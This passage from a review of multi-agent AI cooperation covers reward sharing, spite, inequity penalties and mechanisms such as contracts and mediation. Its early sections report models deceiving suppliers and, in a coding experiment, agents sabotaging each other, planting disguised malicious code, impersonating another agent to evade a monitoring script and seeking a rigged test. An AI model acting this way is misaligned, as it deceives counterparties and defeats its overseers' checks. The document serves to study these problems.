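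By September 2026, the problem extended beyond Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and won three of the four Arena games. Rivalry between models probably isn't the whole explanation, because Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 concerns Vending-Bench 2, in which a model has no rival models to beat. An instruction to make as much money as possible may be enough to produce lies to suppliers, although a cartel also requires competitors.

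### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can end up as rivals even if nobody ranks them or asks them to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models.

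The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

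Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent had first locked the others out. The agents that reached a truce often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and let the fastest win. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

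As the orders were written, only one agent could succeed. The owner of a real program would presumably prefer a working version in any of the three languages to four hours of sabotage, so the conflict came from the instructions and served nobody. Checking whether agents that share a system have compatible tasks, and telling them whom to ask if they don't, would remove it more cheaply than training them to negotiate. (Designers do sometimes give agents opposed objectives on purpose, for example so that one exposes the other's mistakes.)

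### Could competitive training make spite a goal in itself?

In all these cases, harming others was a means to something else, such as a higher rank, more money or a finished task. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry about agents that want to harm others as an end in itself. They call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition includes vengefulness, but not punishment used only to deter.

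The difference matters because a designer can remove a ranking, but an agent would take a spiteful goal with it into settings that have none. Suppose an agent at the depot maximises

its own payoff − *k* × the other firm's payoff.

If *k* = 0, the agent cares only about its own firm, and if *k* = 1, it maximises its firm's lead over the other. Filing false reports changes the agent's result by −0.5 + 2*k*, so the agent gains from it whenever *k* is above 0.25. A moderate amount of spite also makes conflict seem less harmful. If both agents are grabbing and a dispute shuts the depot down, each firm falls from 1 to −5. An agent with *k* = 0 counts this as a loss of 6, but one with *k* = 0.5 counts it as a loss of 3, because the other firm's loss partly makes up for its own.

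Macé and colleagues argue that selection on relative performance could give an agent a direct desire to see others do badly. If training keeps only the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. Training then reinforces whatever leads the agent to lower the others' scores, which might be such a desire. The agent might keep this desire after training, since agents generally have reason to protect their goals.

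They suggest three other routes to spite. A reputation for spite can make others give way, so training might favour it as a form of commitment, especially in games like Chicken. A model might copy it from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Or spite might arise from a failure to generalise. For example, if every agent in training cooperates because defection would bring endless punishment, no agent ever has to punish, so training never corrects a punishment that is far too harsh.

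All of this is conjecture. The experiments above show dishonesty and sabotage in pursuit of other goals, and the coding agents that apologised and cleaned up after a truce don't look spiteful in this sense. A direct test would train one set of agents on rank and another on their own scores in the same games, then see whether agents in either set would give up some of their own score to harm a stranger when no ranking is at stake. Anderson makes a related prediction, also untested, about agents that work in teams. If training rewards each agent for how much it seems to have contributed, agents may learn to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

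Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could select models on their absolute scores and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method depends on having opponents. They also suggest removing Chicken-like games, filtering vengeful examples out of human data, and searching for situations that provoke a model into conflict so that developers can penalise spiteful responses. Penalising spite requires a reliable way to tell it from justified punishment, which doesn't yet exist. Selecting on absolute scores seems the easiest change to adopt, because it changes only how a developer compares agents.

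The main objection is that a less spiteful agent may be easier to exploit. If B's agent knows that A's agent hates to see it win, B's agent may offer better terms to avoid a fight, and A loses this advantage if the developer removes the spite from A's agent. Macé and colleagues reply that other agents could exploit the change only if they noticed it, and that many will lack the information or will already have committed to a bargaining position. They also expect their proposals to matter most when an AI system's goals have already gone wrong, and people then have less reason to want it to bargain well. They consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

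The first part of the reply may not hold for software agents, which can sometimes read each other's code or deal with each other thousands of times. The general concern is realistic, because Opus 4.8 became both more honest and easier to cheat when Anthropic removed the training. But the abilities it lost, spotting fraud and bargaining, don't require a wish to hurt anyone. An agent can also deter exploitation without spite, as tit-for-tat does.

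## Putting other parties' gains into a system's own objective

Removing a ranking takes away an agent's reason to hurt others but gives it no reason to help them. An agent at the depot still grabs the peak because its objective leaves out the 2 that the other firm would gain if the agent spread instead. A designer can add some of that gain to the objective.

### Keeping one share and passing on the rest

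Suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and passes the remaining 1 − *s* to the other. A's agent then maximises

*s* × A's payoff + (1 − *s*) × B's payoff.

Spreading lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, so it changes this mixed reward by −*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 − 3*s*. Spreading therefore raises the mixed reward whenever *s* is below 2/3, whatever B's agent does. The table shows the mixed rewards when both agents use *s* = 0.6.

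| | B spreads | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A spreads** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **A grabs** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

The firms can bring this about by signing a contract that transfers money between them, or a developer can write the weights into the agents' objectives without moving any money. Both methods make the agents behave the same way, but they leave a firm with different amounts if its partner defects. If A's agent spreads and B's grabs, A ends up with 1.2 under the contract and 0 under the changed objective. The contract gives a lone cooperator 3(1 − *s*), which exceeds the fallback of 1 for exactly those values of *s* that make spreading the better choice.

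Even a one-sided transfer can benefit the party that makes it. Suppose only A transfers reward, giving B 51 per cent of what it earns. A's agent still grabs, but B's agent now gets 1.53 by spreading and 1.51 by grabbing, so it spreads. A keeps 49 per cent of 3, or 1.47, which is more than the 1 it would get if both agents grabbed and there were no transfer.

Mixing the parties' gains requires a common unit. If B again counts in units a tenth the size, spreading lowers B's score by 10 on B's scale and raises A's by only 2 on A's scale. B's agent then spreads only if *s* is below 1/6.

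Mixing also doesn't fully solve the stag hunt version of the depot, where A loses 1 and B gains nothing if A's agent spreads while B's grabs. Agents that count both firms equally will still grab if they expect each other to, but they need less trust to spread. Such an agent spreads if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to, while a purely selfish agent needs that chance to be above 50%.

### How much self-interest a group can keep

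The same calculation works for three agents. Suppose each can contribute 1 to a project that gives each of the three 0.5, and each keeps a share *s* of its reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. Before this sharing, a contribution leaves the contributor 0.5 worse off and each of the others 0.5 better off. The contributor's mixed reward changes by −0.5*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.5 − *s*, so contributing raises it when *s* is below 1/2.

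*Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's *self-interest level* as the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best action whatever the others do. When the level is high, agents need to give only a little weight to one another's rewards. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change the level, because agents that would defect in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

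The share of its own reward that a firm can keep can fall quickly as the group grows. Suppose *n* firms use the depot, and a firm that spreads still gives up 1 and creates 2, but the 2 is now divided equally among the others. Each of them passes (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of its reward back to that firm, so spreading leaves that firm better off if *s* is below 2/(*n* + 1). Ten firms can each keep about 18 per cent of their own rewards, and a hundred firms about 2 per cent.

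Willis and colleagues found that a group can often do better by choosing who pays whom. The table applies their formulas to ten firms, using the depot's cost of 1 and benefit of 2.

| Whom a firm helps by spreading | Level with equal transfers to all | Level with the best transfers |
|---|---|---|
| All other firms equally | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One neighbour only | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| All firms, but half as much at each step of distance | 0.18 | at least 0.33 |
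| One central firm, which in turn helps all the others | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If each firm affects only one neighbour, it needs a reward only from that neighbour, and the level stays at 2/3 however many firms join. The central firm in the last row can't limit rewards in this way, because it has to give every other firm a reason to cooperate.

A linear program can find the best transfers for any payoff table, but the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of players. A laptop took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each extra player roughly tripled the time. A player with more at stake could also reasonably object to the result. In one example, one player's payoffs are three times the other's, but the transfers that secure cooperation leave the two with equal amounts. Willis and colleagues suggest paying any surplus into a fund that distributes it to those who cooperated, on terms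 set in advance.

### Estimating the level by training

Most real interactions have no payoff table, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level by experiment, using versions of the orchard and river games described earlier. The researchers trained seven agents on their own rewards alone, then lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept, step by step, to see when the agents stopped behaving selfishly.

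| Share kept | Total reward, orchard | Total reward, river |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Each agent could keep an estimated 0.29 to 0.33 of its own reward in the orchard game and 0.25 to 0.29 in the river game, about twice the 0.14 it would keep if all rewards were split equally. In one recorded river game, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned. If a developer had changed only the agents' objectives, with no real transfers, that agent's owner would have received nothing.

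These estimates come from five training runs per game, and they partly reflect how well the agents learned. One agent alone in the orchard collected more than all seven together ever did. In a third game, where agents eat mushrooms of different colours, sharing rewards didn't help at all. The colour that benefited everyone was also the best long-run choice for a selfish agent, because eating it made more of it grow, but the learning algorithm often failed to find this strategy. Before sharing rewards, a designer should check that the agents' interests really conflict and that the agents aren't just learning badly.

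### One reward for the whole team

If each of *n* agents keeps 1/*n* of its reward and passes an equal part to each of the others, they all maximise the same total. This is the obvious choice for a company that owns every robot in a warehouse, because it doesn't matter which robot earns the reward. With several owners, a higher total can leave one of them worse off, as happened to firm B under timetable K.

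*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem during learning. In a two-player example, training on the summed reward reached a high total, but the first player's reward rose and fell because the updates ignored that player's interests. The paper proposes updates that combine the direction that improves the total, the directions that improve each player's own reward, and a correction that steers learning towards stable solutions. In the example, this method reached a high total while keeping the first player's reward near its peak. However, it requires someone who can calculate how every agent's learning affects the total, which independent firms are unlikely to allow.

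A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents contributed. Suppose *n* depot agents share their total equally and each spreads on a random half of nights. An agent that spreads adds 1/*n* to its own reward, but the other agents' choices also change that reward from night to night. With ten agents, this random variation is about 1.5 times as large as the effect of the agent's own choice, and with a hundred it is about five times as large. An agent in the larger group therefore needs roughly eleven times as many nights to learn that spreading helps. Until then, it may do nothing and still collect its share, which researchers call the *lazy agent* problem.

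Rewarding agents individually for useful steps gives each a clearer signal, but the designer has to reward the right steps. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two simulated cooks separated by a counter, so that one had to pass ingredients to the other. The cooks always split the reward for a delivered soup equally. When they also split the bonuses for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot, they scored 65.6 on average. When bonuses of the same size went only to the cook who performed each step, and passing ingredients earned no bonus, they scored 0.4.

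Urgun and Gungor then had GPT-6.1 Sol revise the rewards. When given measurements of the incentives that each version created, the model designed a reward that averaged 87.2, compared with 37.3 without the measurements. Each average comes from only five training runs, whose scores varied widely. The division of the bonuses would not have affected a learner trained on a single team total, because it receives only the total.

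In an *assistance game*, one person and one machine share the objective of maximising the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does. Suppose A's agent estimates that a new charging plan is worth 2 to its manager with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth nothing on average. If asking first reduces the payoff by 0.1, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 on average, because the manager will veto a bad plan. The agent's own objective therefore gives it a reason to defer to the manager. But this only aligns a machine with its own principal, so it doesn't stop two firms' agents from both taking the peak.

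### Penalties for unequal results

Another approach leaves each agent with its own reward but subtracts a penalty when results are unequal. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human behaviour from economics. For two agents, A's agent maximises

A's payoff − *α* × (the amount by which A is behind) − *β* × (the amount by which A is ahead).

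Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. In the depot game, an agent with the guilt penalty gets 3 − 3*β* if it grabs alone, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when *β* is above 1/3. It then has no incentive to exploit a cooperator. But if the other agent grabs, A's agent gets −3*α* for spreading and 1 for grabbing. Neither penalty applies when both agents grab, because their results are equal. The penalties therefore turn the depot game into a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

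In the 2018 experiments, groups of five small neural networks played early versions of the river and orchard games. An agent could fine another 50 points by giving up 1 of its own. Guilt worked well at the river, where two of the five agents began cleaning regularly, but it required most of the group to have it. Envy worked better in the orchard, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining whoever took too many. The fines also destroyed a large part of the group's gains.

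Part of the benefit came from timing. Overpicking harms the group much later, while an inequality penalty arrives almost immediately, so agents could connect the penalty with what they had just done. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

Envy also brings back the spite that the previous section tried to remove. In one small test, envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining anything. The false fault reports at the depot reduce A's payoff by 0.5 and B's by 2, so they would narrow the gap by 1.5. If A is far enough behind, an envious agent files them whenever *α* is above 1/3.

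### Aiming for a particular split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. They expressed the actual division as an angle,

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and had each agent maximise

own reward − *w* × |target angle − *θ*|.

An angle of 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° that the others get everything. The weight *w* sets how much the target matters. In the depot game, an agent with a target of 45° still grabs when the other agent grabs, because spreading would lower its reward and move the split away from its target. An agent with a target of 90° spreads whatever the other agent does, if *w* is large enough.

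Agents trained in populations of 30, and five were drawn for each game. The equality score runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

| Population | Orchard: total | Orchard: equality | River: total | River: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
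| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists earned a lot in total, but a few of them received most of it. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agent has to eat them, and a few specialised in eating while the rest worked. A designer who looked only at the total would have missed this inequality. The result also counts against trying to secure mutual gain by making every agent as generous as possible.

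McKee and colleagues credit the more equal results to diversity, but they didn't train any uniform populations at 75°. The varied populations may have done better partly because their agents were slightly less altruistic on average. In the orchard, among populations with high average targets, more variation did go with a somewhat higher median reward, but they found no significant such effect at the river.

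### Training language models on moral rewards

The designs from 2018 and 2020 shaped agents that started with no knowledge of the world. A language model already has habits of cooperation, and developers can try to change them with further training. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. The prompts called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model would be less likely to repeat text about the game from its training data.

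They compared several rewards:

- a selfish reward, which was the model's own payoff
- a utilitarian reward, which was the sum of both players' payoffs
- a deontological (duty-based) reward, which subtracted a penalty *ξ* if the model defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round
- the model's own payoff combined with the same penalty

The utilitarian reward, a sum that Piche and colleagues also used in training, favours cooperation even against a player who always defects, because cooperating still raises the total. The deontological reward alone is zero whatever the model does after the other player defects, so it favours neither response. Combining the penalty with the model's own payoff makes the reward depend on the response. If *ξ* is above 1, a depot agent that considers only tonight's reward will spread after the other agent has spread and grab after it has grabbed,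 which is tit-for-tat.

Tennant and colleagues found that the model learned moral strategies, that moral training could undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other matrix games. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen used a simpler method with GPT-4o. They calculated what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would choose in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trained the model to copy those choices.

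It is unclear how far such training generalises. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises both projects for staying within particular games, and argues that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. Both projects also trained models on their answers rather than the reasoning behind them, which makes it harder to tell why a model cooperates.

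The more recent *Social Priors* suggests that language models with prosocial training can still manage a shared resource badly, perhaps because they misjudge how many fish they can take without depleting the stock. When groups of five such models shared a fishery, the fish lasted the full 12 months in only 6 of 15 runs, though they lasted longer than in groups with antisocial training. When one prosocial model joined four reference models with neither kind of training, the fish lasted the year in 14 of 15 runs.

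### When the other side stays selfish

All of these designs are vulnerable to a partner who doesn't adopt them. Both firms would gain if both changed their objectives, but a firm that changes alone gets 0, less than its fallback of 1. Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites similar findings that ethical constraints can encourage language models to cooperate but also make them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

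Competition may then drive out the generous agents. Suppose a fraction *x* of depot agents are generous and always spread, the rest are selfish and always grab, and agents meet at random. Whatever *x* is, the selfish agents average 1 more than the generous ones, so firms that copy whichever agent earns more will gradually switch to selfish agents. As they do, the average payoff across all agents, 1 + *x*, falls from 2 towards 1.

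Generous agents can do better than selfish ones if they mostly meet each other. Suppose two generous agents get 2 each, two selfish agents get 1 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish agent gets 3 and the generous one gets 0. Each agent meets one of its own kind with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random agent, who is generous with probability *x*. A generous agent then averages 2*r* + 2(1 − *r*)*x* and a selfish one averages 1 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*, so generous agents do better if *r* is above 1/2. Firms could raise *r* by choosing their partners, if they can tell which agents are generous.

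The outcome can also depend on how groups form. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play a collective-risk game, in which players who together contribute too little risk losing what they kept. When higher-earning models could spread within a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over and the group succeeded less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. This is probably because a low contributor earns more than the others in its own group, but its groups fail more often.

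One reply is that the firms should commit together. If both sign the exchange at *s* = 0.6, no combination of plans leaves either firm with less than 1, and neither has to trust the other's agent. The deal is also simpler than a contract over particular actions, because it sets one percentage in advance instead of listing what each agent should do in every situation. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits this way, since quotas leave each nation with a reason to overfish.

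The firms still need a way to enforce the deal and measure each other's rewards, and a firm that owes 40 per cent of its takings has a reason to understate them. Some firms may also refuse to sign. In the Chicken version of the depot, a firm that expects the other to hold back can get 3 by grabbing, so it has no reason to accept a deal that gives it 2. Sharing profits may also give competitors less reason to compete on price, which would hurt their customers.

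The other reply is to make generosity depend on how the partner behaves. Suppose A's agent spreads on the first night, and after that counts B's gains only if B's agent spread the night before. If B's agent always grabs, A loses 1 on the first night and nothing after that, so it gets 99 over 100 nights instead of 100. If B's agent follows the same rule as A's, A gets 200.

An agent may not need a changed objective to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent sees only its own reward, which the designer leaves unmodified, and seeks cooperation by modeling its opponent. That suits firms that won't disclose their payoffs. But helping only those partners that cooperate works only as well as the agent can judge their conduct. If a faulty meter makes firm B's agent appear to have taken too much, firm A's agent will withdraw its help even though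 B's agent did nothing wrong.

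## Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

An owner who makes an agent generous takes the risk that other owners won't do the same. A *cooperation mechanism* avoids this risk by changing the rules so that agents that care only about their own scores have a reason to cooperate. The depot's owner could do this by charging 1.5 for grabbing the peak, but many interactions have no owner who can impose charges.

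Five other mechanisms can work without one: repetition, reputation, mediation, contracts, and programs that read each other's code. They leave the agents free to spread or grab as before and add no payoffs from outside. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves what each of them except readable code can achieve, and tests how well language models use them.

### Repetition

Suppose that after each night the two firms meet again with probability *δ*, so neither agent knows which night will be the last. Each agent follows a *grim-trigger* strategy, in which it spreads until either agent grabs and then grabs every night. An agent that grabs first gets 3 instead of 2 that night, and 1 instead of 2 on every later night. It gains 1 once and loses 1 on each later night, of which there are *δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by grabbing first if *δ*/(1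 − *δ*) is at least 1, that is, if *δ* is at least 1/2.

If *δ* is 0.8, the firms can expect five nights together. Steady cooperation is then worth 10 to each, and grabbing from the start is worth 7. If *δ* is 0.4, cooperation is worth about 3.3 and grabbing about 3.7.

The threat is credible because an agent whose partner will grab every night does best to grab too. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies *subgame perfect* because no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point, even one reached only after an agent has deviated. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that tit-for-tat fails this test. If A's agent grabs once, two tit-for-tat agents take turns grabbing alone from then on and average 1.5 a night. When *δ* is above 1/2, B's agent would do better to ignore the grab.

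Repetition needs no outside enforcer, only agents that remember and recognise each other. Its main drawback is that it can sustain too many outcomes, including unequal ones. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if *δ* is high enough, agents can sustain almost any pattern that gives each firm more than the 1 it can secure by itself. For example, A's agent could grab alone every third night while both spread on the other two. A would average 2.33 and B 1.33, and B's agent would accept this because B would otherwise get 1.

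### Reputation

If partners change every night, the victim of a grab may never meet the culprit again, so other agents have to do the punishing. Under one workable norm, every agent starts in good standing and loses it for good if it grabs when its partner is in good standing. Two agents in good standing spread when they meet, and in any other pair both grab. As before, an agent that grabs from a partner in good standing gains 1 tonight and loses 1 on every later night, so *δ* must be at least 1/2.

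The hard part is telling punishment from exploitation. Suppose the record shows that C's agent grabbed from D's last night. Whether that was an offence depends on D's standing, which depends in turn on how D's agent treated its earlier partners, on their standing, and so on. If agents can see only a partner's own actions, an agent that punishes an offender looks like an offender itself, so it may prefer not to punish. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the cooperative outcome is subgame perfect when agents can trace the full history. When agents can see only a partner's own record, the researchers prove only that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats nobody would want to carry out.

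Cooperation that relies on news spreading can also fail suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear from their neighbours about defections. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose a mediator at the depot announces that if both agents delegate, it will spread for both, and if only one does, it will grab for that one. The table gives A's payoff.

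| | B spreads | B grabs | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A spreads** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A grabs** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A gets more from delegating than from grabbing if B also delegates, and no less otherwise, so A can safely delegate without trusting B. The scheme works even for a single night and involves no payments, but the firms must trust the mediator to follow its plan and be able to hand over control of the chargers.

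### Contracts

Under a contract, the agents keep control of their actions but change what those actions earn. Suppose both firms sign an agreement that a firm whose agent grabs pays the other firm *t*. If both agents grab, the payments cancel. An agent facing a partner that spreads gets 2 by spreading and 3 − *t* by grabbing. An agent facing a partner that grabs gets *t* by spreading and 1 by grabbing. Spreading is better in both cases if *t* is above 1. With *t* = 1.5, the game becomes:

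| | B spreads | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A spreads** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A grabs** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and each firm has a reason to sign because it expects 2 with the contract and 1 without it. A lone cooperator receives 1.5 under this contract, but would be left with nothing under the owner's charge of 1.5. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works through the same example with 3 subtracted from every payoff.

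It matters that the payments are conditional and that both sides agree to them beforehand. Letting agents send each other gifts after acting can't change a game's equilibria, because a selfish agent has no reason to pay for something it already has. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a proof that unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Contracts that only oblige agents to take certain actions are weaker than contracts that include payments. In the river game, no selfish agent would sign a contract to clean while others pick apples, but it might accept a fee for each piece of waste it removes. Payments also allow outcomes that would otherwise leave someone worse off. For example, B would accept timetable K only if A compensated it.

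### Programs that read each other's code

The program described earlier, which cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, can replace the mediator. If A submits this program, A gets 2 when B submits the same program, 1 when B submits one that always grabs, and 3 when B submits one that always spreads. These payoffs match the bottom row of the mediator's table.

Versions of this idea date from the 1980s, but the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave it its usual form in 2004. The firms choose programs instead of actions, and the programs read each other before they act. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither firm could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the firms can still submit programs that ignore their input, so two programs that always grab are also an equilibrium.

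Two companies are unlikely to write identical code. Some designs therefore cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, however its authors wrote it. Such proofs are hard to produce for real software, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes having a language model read the other program and infer what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write the programs as well, in repeated games where each program received its opponent's source code. The models wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. A reader that infers can cope with unfamiliar code, but presumably someone could also write code to mislead it. (Agents might also cooperate merely because they are similar, without reading anything.)

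### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues combined known results in a single theorem. If every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to an equilibrium of the original game, the players can get the payoffs of that combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. They can also do so under repetition, or under reputation with full histories, if the chance of another round is high enough. At the depot, the original equilibrium is mutual grabbing and the preferred combination is mutual spreading.

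The proof uses a grim trigger throughout. Everyone plays the preferred combination, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. For mediation and contracts, the proof also covers how the agents choose a mediator or contract. Every agent proposes the same suitable contract, votes only for it, and plays the original equilibrium if it fails. Under this contract, each agent that plays its part collects a large enough sum from each of the others, so the payments cancel when everyone complies.

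The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones. Both agents may still grab every night, refuse every mediator and reject every contract, because accepting a contract has no effect if the other agent rejects it.

Some of these bad equilibria are easier to leave than others. Under repetition, an agent that spreads first against a partner that grabs loses 1 that night. An agent that delegates to the mediator loses nothing if the other agent doesn't delegate, and a firm that signs a contract requiring both signatures loses nothing if the other firm refuses. An agent that is unsure of its partner can therefore try a mediator or a contract without risk, but not repetition or reputation.

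### What language models did with the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models reach the good equilibria by having six of them play four social dilemmas. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with the depot's payoffs, a price-setting version of the quality game described earlier, a game of trust between an investor and a business, and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two because it played both with and without reasoning.

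The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and hid the names of the games. With repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied. Every match-up ran three times, except with reputation, where the models changed partners instead. The experiments produced more than 50,000 decisions.

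A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection | Prisoner's dilemma payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
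| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – | 1.41 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | – | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

The selection column shows what happens if users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. The researchers started with equal shares of the six models and simulated 1,000 steps in which the better earners spread. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With a mechanism, the models that cooperated well took over.

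This is encouraging because competition usually works against generous agents. But part of the rise comes from losing the models that couldn't use the mechanism, such as GPT-4o, which scored only 0.243 under mediation. The simulation also changes only how common each of six fixed models is. A model trained to beat the mechanism might find weaknesses that these six didn't look for, which Tewolde lists as a question for further work.

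The ranking depends on the game. In the trust game, repetition came first, with an average payoff of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for contracts. In the price game, both forms of reputation did slightly worse than no mechanism. In a stag hunt, run as an additional check, reputation worked almost perfectly and contracts helped least, apparently because they confused the weaker models.

Reputation may have done poorly in the dilemmas partly because it requires so much interpretation. Models have to read and judge a partner's history, whereas a contract states the new payoffs. The models' reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. They even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. The fuller records, which the theorem needs, made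 the results worse. Models can try mediation and contracts without risk, which probably also contributed to the gap.

Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular implementations, not families of mechanisms. The voting stage may have helped mediation and contracts, because one good proposal was often enough for everybody. The reputation systems gave models no agreed norm for judging what they saw, and a system that labelled agents as in good or bad standing might do much better.

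An average across agents can also obscure one agent's loss. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had kept everything, while the Qwen model earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. Claude's figure varied widely between repeats, but it shows that an agent can agree to a contract that leaves its owner with less than the fallback.

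### Contracts between agents that learn from scratch

CoopEval proves that good equilibria exist. Christoffersen and colleagues proved a stronger result for contracts: every subgame perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. Their setting is also more general than a single table of payoffs, since the agents act many times in a changing environment. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that specifies payments for every situation and action, plus a payment on signing. The contract takes effect only if all the others accept.

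The proposer wants the total to be as large as possible, because the others will accept any contract that gives them at least what they would get without one, and the proposer can keep the rest. At the depot, the highest total is 4 and B would get 1 without a contract, so A's agent proposes a contract that makes both agents spread and charges B 1 for signing. A ends up with 3 and B with 1, so B has no reason to refuse but gains nothing from the contract.

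The result assumes that agents can see the whole situation and everyone's actions, that large enough payments are possible, that rewards are comparable across agents, and that only one agent makes proposals. With several proposers, total reward can fall short, because an agent may distort the situation to get better terms when another agent makes an offer.

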